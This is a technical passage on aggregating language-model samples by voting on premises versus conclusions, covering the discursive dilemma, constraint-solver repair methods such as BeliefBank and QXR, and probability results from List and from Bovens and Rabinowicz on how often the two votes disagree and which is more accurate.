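The folder has four candidates, but ten unconnected yes/no premises have 1,024 combinations and fifty have about $10^{15}$. Endriss and colleagues prove that computing the distance rule is, in general, $\Theta_2^p$-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer could solve quickly with a small number of calls to a solver for NP problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. No known method is fast on every case. The step vote takes polynomial time if the premises are the basic claims from which every other claim follows, because the program only counts votes and applies the logic.

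Their proof also suggests how to write a program for the distance rule. The program asks whether any consistent set has at most *K* disagreements with the samples, and halves the range of possible values of *K* after each reply. With 50 issues and 100 samples there can be at most 5,000 disagreements, so about 13 questions find the minimum. Each question becomes a set of inequalities over variables that are 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". For the folder, with $x_P$, $x_Q$ and $x_R$ for the two premises and the conclusion, the connection rule becomes

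$$x_R \le x_P, \qquad x_R \le x_Q, \qquad x_P + x_Q \le x_R + 1$$

Standard software can often solve such systems, though the worst cases take far too long. Slavkovik makes a similar point about the whole field, that many problems in logic are hard to compute in theory but people have still found ways to optimise them. Some cases avoid the difficulty. When independent premises combine by a single "and", the test $a_j + c > n$ takes only one comparison per premise. Restricting the candidates to sets that appear among the samples also makes the search easy, because the program only has to compare the samples with one another.

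### Repairing answers with a constraint solver

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to language models before voting over samples became common. It stored a question-answering model's yes/no answers about animals and plants, together with 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". It weighted each answer by the model's confidence and gave each rule a weight too. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then looked for the truth values that minimized the total weight of reversed answers and broken rules. This reversed answers that clashed with many others.

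For example, the model answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate, which violates the rules. Rejecting "plant" would have contradicted other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". After all the questions, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied had risen from 72.5% to 96.0%, and the F1 score from 69.3% to 85.8%. The F1 score combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of its accepted statements that are true.

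The distance rule has the same structure, with votes in place of the model's confidence. Reversing an issue-by-issue majority verdict adds as many disagreements with the samples as the margin by which that verdict won. In the seven-sample profile, each premise won by three votes and the decision to keep the folder won by one, so reversing the decision restores consistency with the fewest added disagreements. In the five-sample profile, each premise won by one vote and the decision by three, so rejecting a premise adds the fewest. A MaxSAT solver that used these margins as weights and treated the connection rule as a hard constraint would compute the distance rule.

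BeliefBank's gains depended on the kind of mistakes its model made. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, so rules that make one statement exclude another could catch many of its errors. Enforcing consistency can also make a right answer wrong. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linking such features to cats outweighed one strong rule, and the solver changed the answer to say that a rat is a cat.

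Later systems were designed to work without hand-made rules. ConCoRD, the method in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), uses a second model to estimate whether one answer supports or contradicts another, and re-ranks the answers accordingly. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) has the model generate a tree of explanations for and against a claim, including explanations of those explanations. A MaxSAT solver then chooses truth values for the claim and all the explanations together. Both methods avoid retraining the model, but their rules are only as accurate as the relations that a model finds.

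#### Checking a whole case file

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applied solver repair to current reasoning models. Its benchmark contains 390 case files, such as schedules and access rules, with groups of about five connected questions. The model must classify a statement as proved, refuted or left open by the file. The system translates each answer into logic, and a solver checks it against the file and the earlier answers. If the solver finds a contradiction, it identifies the answers responsible and the model proposes a revision.

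| DeepSeek-R1 | Correct answers | Consistent groups of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer per question | 80% | 56% |
| Vote over 20 samples per question | 86% | 63% |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% |

Voting still left 37% of the groups inconsistent, because each question had its own vote. Repair was nearly as accurate as voting and took less time, about 1.6 times as long as direct answering compared with about 2.8 times for voting. The other four models in the full comparison showed the same pattern. However, not all of the inconsistent groups are discursive dilemmas. A group also counts as inconsistent if a single answer contradicts the file, and the samples for different questions don't form complete judgment sets.

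The repair procedure is designed to withdraw as few earlier answers as possible, so its results depend somewhat on the order of the questions, as they do in sequential voting. Salla and colleagues also propose combining repair with voting. For each question, this version discards samples that contradict the answers already accepted and takes a vote among the rest. In both versions, the solver can guarantee only that the logical formulas are consistent, and the model that translates answers into those formulas sometimes omits a claim or adds one that the answer did not make.

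#### Conflicts among three or more claims

Checking findings in pairs misses the discursive dilemma, because any two of the folder findings are compatible and only the three together contradict the rule. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets can also be inconsistent even when every pair in them is compatible. A system like ConCoRD, which estimates relations between pairs of answers, could therefore miss the contradiction in the folder findings.

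Their own system, QXR, uses a language model to check whether a set of claims can all be true, so it doesn't need to translate them into logic. If they can't all be true, QXR searches for a minimal conflict, which is an inconsistent group that becomes consistent when any one claim is removed. It splits the set and tests the parts alongside other claims, so that it can find conflicts that cross the split. It then deletes a small number of claims that together break all the conflicts found so far, and repeats the search until the model finds no more.

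In one test, He and colleagues gave models sets of 24 to 32 factual claims with two to six planted contradictions. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept when asked to pick the largest consistent subset in one step, and 97% with the QXR method. On a second set of problems, where the conflicts were often simpler, the same model did slightly better without QXR. The method is most useful when a few conflicts are hidden among many sound claims.

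QXR deletes claims instead of reversing them, so the set it returns may be incomplete. For the folder findings, deleting any one of the three verdicts restores consistency, so the program has to choose among them. QXR could also delete the connection rule, unless the programmer protects that rule. He et al. suggest giving each claim a penalty for deletion, which would solve both problems. If the rule had a very high penalty and each verdict's penalty were its margin of victory, QXR would delete the same verdict that the distance rule reverses in the seven-sample profile. But QXR's formal guarantees assume a perfect judge, and a language model can miss a conflict or report one that doesn't exist.

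### Auditing the points where samples part

Counting disagreements ignores which sample has the better evidence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a program that compares the samples' reasoning at the points where they diverge. It splits each sample into steps and arranges them in a tree. Samples share a branch while their steps have similar embeddings and fork where they don't. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It judges their facts, logic and assumptions, then chooses a branch. The program can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

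In the folder example, the tree might first fork over whether the user's request covers the folder, with samples 1 and 2 on the "yes" branch and sample 3 on the "no" branch. If the auditor finds that the request covers the folder, it moves to the next fork, where samples 1 and 2 disagree about the backup. It ends on the path of a single sample, which has a complete set of verdicts. The method therefore resembles whole-set selection, except that it chooses by evidence instead of a count. One drawback is that sample 3 also found a good backup, and the system may discard that evidence once it rejects the sample's reading of the request.

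An auditor can still be swayed by how many agents support each side, because language models tend to favor the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and varied how much support each branch had. They tested the system with small Llama and Qwen models in four multi-agent frameworks that end in a vote. Replacing that vote with AgentAuditor raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points on average across four benchmarks.

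AgentAuditor improves on majority voting in cases where most agents are wrong but at least one is right, which a majority vote always gets wrong. On GSM8K, it found the right answer in 65% of these cases and kept the right answer in 97% of cases where the majority was correct. At these rates, it gets more answers right overall than majority voting if there is at least one case with a correct minority for every 24 with a correct majority. With Qwen-7B, the strongest model in a separate comparison, the gain on GSM8K was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, since the vote was already right more than 92% of the time. The method can't help when every sample makes the same mistake.

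The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a method like this, because it covers rules that use only the members' verdicts, and the auditor also reads their arguments. But the result can still be inconsistent. The chosen path is only as consistent as the sample it follows, and a loose similarity test could merge "the backup contains the folder" with its denial. The auditor may also re-solve the problem itself if several branches survive with different answers. Yang and colleagues measure accuracy and state no guarantee of consistency.

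### Writing a new solution from all the samples

Other systems have a model read the samples and write a new solution, as CRAFT does from its graph of shared steps. AggLM (2025) is a model trained to review several candidate solutions and combine them into a final one. Recursive self-aggregation (2025) keeps a pool of solutions and repeatedly prompts a model to merge small groups of them into better ones. Such a model can combine correct steps from different samples to reach an answer that none of them gave, which neither global plurality nor the audit of a single path can do.

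This freedom also removes the formal guarantee of consistency. The distance rule chooses only among consistent sets, but a model that writes free text can produce an inconsistent one. Given the three folder samples, it could write that the request covers the folder, that the backup is good and that the agent should keep the folder, which is the contradiction that whole-set selection is meant to avoid. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't directly penalise this, since the answer may be right even if the reasons don't support it. Repeating the process doesn't create a guarantee either, because any round can produce an inconsistent set.

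A designer can guarantee that the stated verdicts are consistent by checking them with ordinary code, provided the connection rule is written correctly. The model reads the samples and writes a solution with an explicit verdict on each premise, and the code checks those verdicts against the rule. If the check fails, the program can ask for another attempt, and after a fixed number of failures it can fall back on the distance rule. For open questions, where nobody has written the rule down, a model must also work out how the claims depend on one another, and the guarantee covers only the connections it finds.

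## How often the two votes disagree

Under the rule "R if and only if P and Q", a consistent sample holds one of four judgment sets: both premises, only P, only Q, or neither. Whether the step vote and the answer vote disagree depends only on how many samples hold each set. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, gives the exact condition. Let $n_{PQ}$ be the number of members who accept both premises, $n_{P\neg Q}$ the number who accept only P, and $n_{\neg PQ}$ the number who accept only Q. Issue-by-issue majority voting then contradicts itself if and only if

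$$n_{PQ} + n_{P\neg Q} > \frac{n}{2}, \qquad n_{PQ} + n_{\neg PQ} > \frac{n}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n_{PQ} < \frac{n}{2}$$

In other words, each premise has a majority but fewer than half the members accept both, so the step vote accepts R and the answer vote rejects it. Since the reverse cannot happen among consistent members, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) also notes, the chance of disagreement with an odd number of samples is a simple difference:

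$$\Pr(\text{disagree}) = \Pr(\text{step vote accepts } R) - \Pr(\text{answer vote accepts } R)$$

For a rule that joins its premises with "or", the same results hold with "yes" and "no" swapped.

### List's probability model

List assumes that the members judge independently and that the probabilities of the four judgment sets are the same for every member. With three members, a contradiction arises only when one member accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. These three sets can be distributed among the members in six ways, so the chance of a contradiction is $6\,p_{PQ}\,p_{P\neg Q}\,p_{\neg PQ}$. If all four sets are equally likely, this is $6 \times 0.25^3$, or 9.4%. The maximum is 22.2%, when the three sets in the formula each have a probability of one third.

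For larger groups, List adds up the probabilities of all the mixtures that meet the condition. The table gives some of his results. A revised version of the paper appeared as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005).

| Chance of both, only P, only Q, neither | n = 3 | n = 11 | n = 51 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
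| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 11.3% | 32.1% | 58.2% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.49, 0.20, 0.20, 0.11 | 11.8% | 35.7% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 0.51, 0.20, 0.20, 0.09 | 12.2% | 34.3% | 44.1% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 | 13.2% | 29.9% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 21.6% | 61.9% | 97.6% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The top row shows 25% because each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win a quarter of the time, while a conclusion with 25% support almost never wins in a large group.

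In the other rows, the chance of a contradiction tends to 1 or to 0 as the group grows, again because of the law of large numbers. List proves that it tends to 1 if the probabilities themselves meet his condition, meaning that a member accepts P more than half the time and Q more than half the time, but both less than half the time. If any of these three inequalities is reversed, it tends to 0.

Near the boundary, the disagreement rate approaches its limit slowly as members are added. A member accepts both premises 49% of the time in one row and 51% in the next, and the two rows have opposite limits. Yet with 11 members the votes disagree about equally often in both rows, and even with 101 the rates have only reached 58% in the first and 42% in the second.

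### Why the model fits samples so well

Identical probabilities and independence are simplifying assumptions for judges or voters, but the sampling procedure guarantees both for language model samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes each sample as a separate draw $(z_i, y_i) \sim p(\cdot \mid x)$, where $z_i$ is the reasoning, $y_i$ the answer and $x$ the prompt. As long as the model, prompt and settings stay the same and no sample is conditioned on another, every draw comes from the same distribution and is independent of the rest given the prompt. Any mistake the samples share is already part of that distribution, so it doesn't make the draws dependent.

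Each prompt therefore has its own four probabilities, and drawing more samples brings the vote shares closer to them. If the probabilities meet List's condition, the chance of a contradiction approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. With the probabilities in the bottom row of the table, going from 3 samples to 51 raises the chance of disagreement from 22% to 98%. A system that draws more samples when the two votes disagree will resolve the disagreements that arose by chance and confirm the others. Over a large set of prompts, the rate of disagreement approaches the share of prompts whose probabilities meet the condition as the number of samples per prompt grows, apart from borderline cases.

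The two votes can disagree in the long run only if no single judgment set has a probability above one half. If one does, the majority eventually matches that set on every issue and is as consistent as the set itself. Anything that concentrates a model's samples on one line of reasoning should therefore make disagreement rarer. Longer reasoning may do this, since in Althoubi's comparison, turning on the reasoning mode reduced the number of distinct answers on a set of maths problems from 522 to 339. But that count covers only answers, and samples that all answer "no" can still give different reasons.

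### Competence on the premises is not enough

Theorem 4 of Dietrich and List seems to contradict this. It assumes that members judge independently, have identical probabilities and are competent on every issue. On a yes/no issue, competence means being right with a probability above 50%, whatever the truth is. On a numerical issue, it means that the probability of not guessing too low and the probability of not guessing too high are each above 50%. Under these assumptions, the median (the majority verdict on yes/no issues) becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its chance of being right on each issue tends to 1. Because the truth is consistent, the chance of a contradiction tends to 0.

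The two results are consistent, because "every issue" includes the conclusion. Suppose both premises are true and a sample independently judges each correctly 60% of the time. It accepts both $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time, so it is competent on each premise but not on the conclusion. Theorem 4 then doesn't apply, and List's condition for a certain contradiction is met. To be competent on the conclusion, samples must judge each premise correctly more than about 71% of the time, the same threshold as for the answer vote in Hartmann and colleagues' model.

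If a premise is false and samples are right about each premise more than 50% of the time, the chance that the two votes disagree approaches zero as the number of samples grows, because both votes come to reject the conclusion. The table shows the chance of disagreement when samples are right about each premise 60% of the time.

| Number of samples | Both premises true | One premise false |
|---|---|---|
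| 3 | 12% | 8% |
| 11 | 40% | 16% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% |

As the number of samples grows, disagreement with one false premise first becomes more common and then almost disappears. A designer who tested the system with 3 and 11 samples could wrongly conclude that disagreement would keep rising.

The two votes often disagree when a decision depends on many conditions, even if the samples are good. List shows that when all *k* conditions are met, the competence needed to avoid disagreement is $\sqrt[k]{0.5}$, which approaches 100% as *k* grows. Suppose an action requires ten conditions, all of which are in fact met, and each sample judges each condition correctly 90% of the time. The two votes then disagree 47% of the time with three samples and 85% of the time with eleven.

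List contrasts this with Condorcet's cycles of majority preferences. As the group grows, the chance of such a cycle tends to 0 if voters are only slightly more likely to favour the best option than any other. The chance of a discursive dilemma instead tends to 1 if voters are only slightly better than chance at judging each of two true premises.

Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 very unrealistic. People share evidence, which makes their judgments depend on one another, and the evidence can mislead them. Dietrich and List handle shared evidence by including every common cause in their description of the situation, so that the judgments are independent once the situation is fixed. For samples, the common causes are the model and the prompt. Both are fixed, but competence then varies from prompt to prompt. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that on 5.5–10%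 of tasks, depending on the model, an agent took nearly the same actions in every run and gave a wrong answer in most of them.

Their Theorem 5 allows for this by requiring only that members tend to be competent, meaning that a competence of $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$ is at least as probable as one of $\frac{1}{2} - \epsilon$. Larger groups are still more accurate on such issues, but their accuracy no longer converges to 100%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that contradictions will vanish. But a misleading prompt doesn't always cause a contradiction. If 90% of samples wrongly reject P, both votes reject the conclusion.

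### Mixing prompts, settings or models

List's convergence result leaves out borderline distributions and assumes that all voters share the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, remove both restrictions. In their model, an adversary picks a probability distribution for each voter from a given set, and each voter then judges at random, independently of the others. The adversary tries to make a contradiction as likely as possible or, in a second version, as unlikely as possible. The analysis covers any number of premises, any connection rule and any fixed thresholds for acceptance, provided that every judgment set has at least some minimum probability.

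As the number of voters *n* grows, the chance of a contradiction can behave in only four ways:

- It is exactly 0 if no profile of that size is contradictory.
- It shrinks exponentially, written $\exp(-\Theta(n))$, if the distributions lie safely on the consistent side.
- It shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the conclusion merely repeats or negates one premise with a matching threshold, so that only ties cause trouble.
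- Otherwise it does not vanish, written $\Theta(1)$.

With at least three samples from a single prompt and the rule "R if and only if P and Q", the chance that the two votes disagree either declines exponentially with the number of samples or is $\Theta(1)$, meaning it stays above a positive constant. The $\Theta(1)$ case includes the distributions for which List proves that disagreement becomes certain as the number of samples grows. It also includes borderline distributions. If the four possible sets of judgments are equally likely, the chance stays near 25%. If samples accept each premise more than half the time and both exactly half the time, it tends to 50%.

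The semi-random model matters for systems that vary the prompt or the settings to get more diverse samples. Ling and colleagues, for example, draw CRAFT's five solutions at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.0 where the model allows it, so those samples don't share one distribution. The votes in such a system depend on the average of the distributions, which can meet List's condition even if none of the individual distributions does. Suppose a designer words the folder question in three ways. One wording leads 94% of samples to find the deletion both authorised and reversible, another leads 94% to find it only authorised, and the third leads 94% to find it only reversible. With any one wording, nearly all the samples agree, and so do the two votes. If the system draws equal numbers of samples from all three wordings, about a third reach each of these three conclusions, and in a large batch the two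 votes almost certainly disagree.

Mixing different kinds of voters is safe when every possible average of their distributions gives a consistent result. An earlier version of *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) gives an example in which the adversary chooses between voters who accept both premises 64% of the time and voters who do so 70% of the time, with the other three combinations of judgments on the premises equally likely. However the adversary mixes them, the chance of a contradiction falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. Simulations with a million trials for each assignment agree with the theorem.

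### When a sample's premises go together

The calculations for competent samples assume that a sample's verdicts on the two premises are independent. List warns that his results depend heavily on this assumption. If a sample is right about P exactly when it is right about Q, its competence on the conclusion equals its competence on each premise, and the two votes never disagree.

When the verdicts on the two premises are neither independent nor perfectly dependent, the result depends on the share of samples that accept both. If samples accept each premise 60% of the time, that share can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In the long run, the votes disagree if it is below 50% and agree if it is above. A share of 50% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between the two verdicts, so a weak correlation is not enough to prevent disagreement in a large batch, though it helps more in a small one.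 With three samples, the chance of disagreement is 12% if the verdicts are independent and 3% if half the samples accept both premises. It rises to 19% if samples that reject one premise always accept the other.

A sample based on a careful reading of the whole case may get both premises right, which would make the verdicts on the premises positively correlated. But a model may also settle on an answer early and then generate reasons that fit it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of small open models with ellipses and checked whether their answers changed. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, no more than 20% of answers changed. Inserting reasoning for the opposite answer instead often made the models switch, so the early answer was not final.

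Disagreement could be much more likely under an "and" rule if the model chooses an answer first and then writes reasons to fit it. A "yes" requires accepting every premise, but a "no" requires rejecting only one. Suppose that 10% of samples answer "yes", 45% answer "no" by rejecting only P, and 45% answer "no" by rejecting only Q. Each premise then has 55% support, so in a large enough batch the step vote would accept a conclusion that 90% of samples reject. If the "no" samples all rejected the same premise, or all rejected both, the votes would agree.

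### When a sample's answer does not follow from its steps

Every sample so far has followed the connection rule, but real samples sometimes break it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives the example of a response that derives x = 3, confirms it by substitution and then states x = 5 as its final answer. *ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes samples that go wrong only in the last step, and others that reason correctly but give the answer in a format that the answer-matching program does not recognise. A sample with an unrecognised answer could still count in a step vote but would be missing from the answer vote.

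If a sample's final answer doesn't follow from its own reasoning steps, the two votes can disagree even when there is only one sample or when all the samples accept the same premises. List leaves inconsistent members out of his model and notes that this exclusion makes collective contradictions less likely.

How much these slips matter depends on whether they favour one answer. Let *s* be the share of samples whose steps support "yes", and let *e* be the chance that a sample states the opposite of what its steps support. The share that answers "yes" is $s(1-e) + (1-s)e$, which can be rewritten as

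$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(s - \frac{1}{2}\right)(1 - 2e)$$

As long as the slip rate *e* is below one half, random slips shrink the majority but do not reverse it over many samples. With a slip rate of 10%, for example, 60% support becomes 58%.

Slips in one direction can reverse the answer vote. If 55% of samples have steps that support the deletion, but a tenth of those samples cautiously answer "no" anyway, only 49.5% answer "yes". Slips towards "yes" can also make the answer vote accept a conclusion that the step vote rejects, which is impossible when every sample is consistent. Suppose 90% of samples accept P, 48% accept Q and 45% accept both. The step vote rejects the conclusion because Q lacks a majority. If a tenth of the samples whose steps support "no" still answer "yes", the share of "yes" answers rises to 50.5%, and in a large enough batch the answer vote accepts the conclusion.

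A sample's final answer can also be an unreliable guide to where its reasoning leads. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) split a reasoning trace into segments, had the model continue from the end of each segment, and collected the answers. The most common answer was often considerably more accurate than the original trace's final answer.

### The nearest data

No published study appears to take both a step vote and an answer vote on the same samples and count how often they differ. The closest studies compare whole systems or relate the steps of single samples to their answers.

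The accuracy scores of CRAFT and self-consistency limit how often the two can disagree. With GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, CRAFT was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, so the two gave different answers on at least 4.4% of the problems. They differed on at most 38.4%, the sum of their error rates, because they agree whenever both are correct. Across the eight combinations of model and problem set, the lower limit ranges from 0.6% to 25.6%. But these limits apply to the complete systems, and much of CRAFT's advantage does not come from voting.

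Another test by Ling and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of counting steps. When they removed the graph that merges the links between steps, accuracy fell in all eight cases, by 0.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But the graph also sets the order in which the model writes the steps, so the drop does not come from the vote alone.

*ConsensusBench* relates steps to answers within single samples. Yan and colleagues took correct solutions by several models to the same maths problem and had GPT-5.2 extract the intermediate results that kept recurring. They then measured the share of these results that each new sample reached. On average, this share was 17 to 34 percentage points higher for correct samples than for incorrect ones. But in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect sample, the correct one had the higher share only 63% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, with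 ties counted as half. Reaching the usual steps is therefore only a moderate sign of a right answer, so the two votes could differ. The study cannot show how often they do, because it takes its steps only from correct solutions.

List cites a study of human voters in a 1990 California referendum. The majority accepted two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters in the sample had chosen that exact combination. If a further decision had depended on this combination, and voters had also voted on that decision directly, the two results would almost certainly have disagreed.

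Liu and Xia say data are scarce because courts and similar bodies decide rarely, in private and with much at stake. These obstacles don't apply to language models, so a researcher could take rules with a fixed list of premises, ask each sample for a verdict on every premise and on the conclusion, and record how often each judgment set occurs. If the samples are consistent, those frequencies are enough to estimate how often the two votes would disagree for any number of samples. However, asking for explicit verdicts may change the answers.

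The researcher would also have to separate true discursive dilemmas from cases where samples contradict their own steps, and methods for this already exist. *RFEval* (2026) has a model separately label the positions taken in a response's explanation and in its final answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows four language models the question and the reasoning, asks which answer the reasoning supports, and takes a majority vote of their replies.

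## Which vote is more often right

When the two votes disagree under an "and" rule, the step vote accepts the conclusion and the answer vote rejects it, so the step vote is right if the conclusion is true and wrong otherwise. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, asked how often each procedure gives the correct answer. Their example is a university that grants tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research. The faculty can vote on tenure directly, or vote on teaching and research separately and grant tenure if both pass. The full version of their analysis is *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006).

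They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, which is the yes/no case of Dietrich and List's result. It says that as a group of independent, competent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right. They apply the theorem to two premises, P and Q. They assume that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right about each premise, and that a mistake about one premise doesn't make a mistake about the other more likely.

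### Two votes at 60% competence

Suppose that samples are right about each premise 60% of the time and that the four possible states of the world (both premises true, only P, only Q, neither) are equally likely. With three samples, the chance that the majority is right about one premise is

$$m = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.648$$

If both premises are true, the step vote is right only when both majorities are right, which has probability $m^2$, or 42.0%. If only P is true, the step vote is wrong only when it accepts both premises, meaning the majority is right on P and wrong on Q. This has probability $m(1-m)$, so the step vote is right 77.2% of the time. If neither premise is true, the step vote is wrong only when both majorities are wrong, so it is right with probability $1-(1-m)^2$, or 87.6%.

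A single sample accepts both premises 36% of the time if both are true, 24% if only one is true and 16% if neither is. These figures determine how often at least two of three samples give the right answer, which is how often the answer vote is right.

| State of the world | Answer vote, 3 samples | Step vote, 3 samples | Answer vote, very many | Step vote, very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 29.5% | 42.0% | 0% | 100% |
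| Only P true | 85.5% | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Only Q true | 85.5% | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither true | 93.1% | 87.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 73.4% | 71.0% | 75% | 100% |

With three samples, the answer vote is right slightly more often. It still leads with nine samples, by 77.5% to 76.9%, but with eleven the step vote leads by 78.4% to 77.6%. With 101 samples, the step vote is right 97.9% of the time, while the answer vote has fallen back to 75.0%.

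The answer vote stops improving because only 36% of samples accept both premises when both are true, so a large batch always misses a true conjunction. As in Hartmann and colleagues' model, the answer vote recovers once *p* is above $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.707, because more than half the samples then accept both true premises. List proves that above this threshold both votes converge to the truth in every state, while between 0.5 and 0.707 only the step vote does.

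An accuracy of 75% is no better than always answering "no" without drawing any samples, because the conclusion is true in only one of the four states. At 60% competence, neither vote beats that baseline with three samples, and with a very large batch the answer vote also always gives "no".

### Why the answer vote starts ahead

With three samples, the votes disagree only when each premise passes by two votes to one. If a premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the odds that the majority is right after a lead of *d* votes are $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^d$ to one, as in MAKER's race between two moves. At 60% competence ($p = 0.6$), a lead of one vote makes a premise 60% likely to be true. The probability that both premises are true is then $0.6 \times 0.6$, or 36%, so "no" is the better answer even though each premise is probably true on its own.

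The step vote treats a narrow majority the same as a large one, though a narrow majority is less likely to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) measure the difference for a single question in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the split is 8–6.

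Narrow majorities become rarer as the number of samples grows. At 60% competence, the correct side leads by about 20 votes on average among 101 samples, and even a lead of three votes on each premise makes the conjunction 60% likely. Higher competence also favors the step vote when there are few samples. After two 2–1 votes the conjunction has probability $p^2$, so with three samples and equally likely states, the step vote is more accurate exactly when *p* is above 0.707. At 80% competence, the step vote is right 90.1% of the time and the answer vote 89.1%.

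A program given its samples' competence could turn the two vote margins into probabilities, multiply them and accept the conclusion if the product was above one half. No other rule is right more often, because in this model the two vote counts contain all the relevant evidence. With three samples at 60% competence, however, this rule is right only 75.4% of the time, because three weak samples provide little evidence.

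### Right for the right reasons

A sample can reach the right answer despite being wrong about the premises. If only P is true, a sample that rejects P and accepts Q is wrong about both premises but still correctly answers "no". In that state, 76% of samples give the right answer at 60% competence, and more than half of those are wrong about at least one premise. This can happen only when the conclusion is false, because accepting a true conjunction requires getting both premises right.

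Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore use a second standard, reaching the truth for the right reasons. The step vote meets it if a majority is right about each premise, while the answer vote meets it only if the same majority is right about both. The step vote can never do worse than the answer vote on this standard, because a majority that is right about both premises is also a majority on each. It can do better, because the majorities that are right about P and about Q may consist of different voters.

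The gap can be very large. In the 60% case with three samples, the step vote is right for the right reasons 42.0% of the time and the answer vote 29.5%. With 101 samples, the figures are 95.9% and 0.2%. The answer vote with 101 samples still gives the right answer three times in four, but almost never because most samples got every step right.

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that if only the answer matters, the step vote is better in most situations, but the answer vote is better when there are few voters, their competence is low and the premises are seldom true. They add that where the answer vote is more reliable, it may also be the better source of knowledge if, as reliabilist philosophers hold, knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable method.

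### How common and how costly each mistake is

The 60% case assumes that each premise is true half the time. If premises are true more often, more of the step vote's acceptances are correct. With three samples at 60% competence, the step vote becomes more accurate than the answer vote once each premise is true in more than about 62% of cases. The step vote could therefore be better for an agent that mostly receives permitted requests, and the answer vote for one that mostly receives forbidden requests, even if their samples were equally good.

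*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the two votes without using the base rate. It measures the false negative rate, the chance of rejecting a true conclusion, and the false positive rate, the chance of accepting a false one. For false positives it takes the worst case, in which exactly one premise is true. A program that always answers "no" therefore doesn't score better when false conclusions are common. When the two rates are weighted equally, the step vote has a lower average error than the answer vote for every odd group of three or more and every competence between 50% and 100%. With three samples and 60% competence, the average is 40% for the step vote and 42% for the answer vote.

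This doesn't contradict Bovens and Rabinowicz, because using equal weights means assuming that the conclusion is true half the time, whereas in the worked case it is true a quarter of the time.

The result changes if a wrong "yes" is worse than a wrong "no". Let *w* be the weight on false positives and $1-w$ the weight on false negatives. With three voters, the step vote is better exactly when *p* is above *w*. If wrongly deleting a folder counts three times as much as wrongly keeping one, *w* is 0.75, so the step vote is better only if the samples are right about each premise more than 75% of the time. With five or more voters, the required accuracy is somewhat lower.

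Alabert and Farré also test a rule they call path-by-path. It accepts the conclusion if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. This is the test $a_j + c > n$ from whole-set selection, so their rule is the plain distance rule with ties counted as "no". With three or five voters it always agrees with the answer vote. With seven or more, its accuracy under equal weights lies between those of the other two rules. *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma* (Alabert, Farré and Montes, 2023) later extended the search from these three rules to a much wider class.

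When a rule joins its premises with "or", the pattern reverses. With a large batch and moderate competence, the answer vote always accepts the conclusion even when it is false. For example, if a request can be refused on any of ten grounds, none of which applies, and each sample judges each ground correctly 90% of the time, about 65% of samples will wrongly find at least one that applies. The answer vote therefore refuses the request, while the step vote correctly rejects every ground.

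### Voters who adjust their votes

All these results assume that voters report what they believe. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) studies voters who all want the right decision and vote in whatever way makes it most likely, even if that means not reporting what they believe. Such a voter reasons that a vote matters only when the others are nearly tied, and that a near tie is evidence about the truth. The paper compares equilibria, in which no voter could improve the expected result by voting differently.

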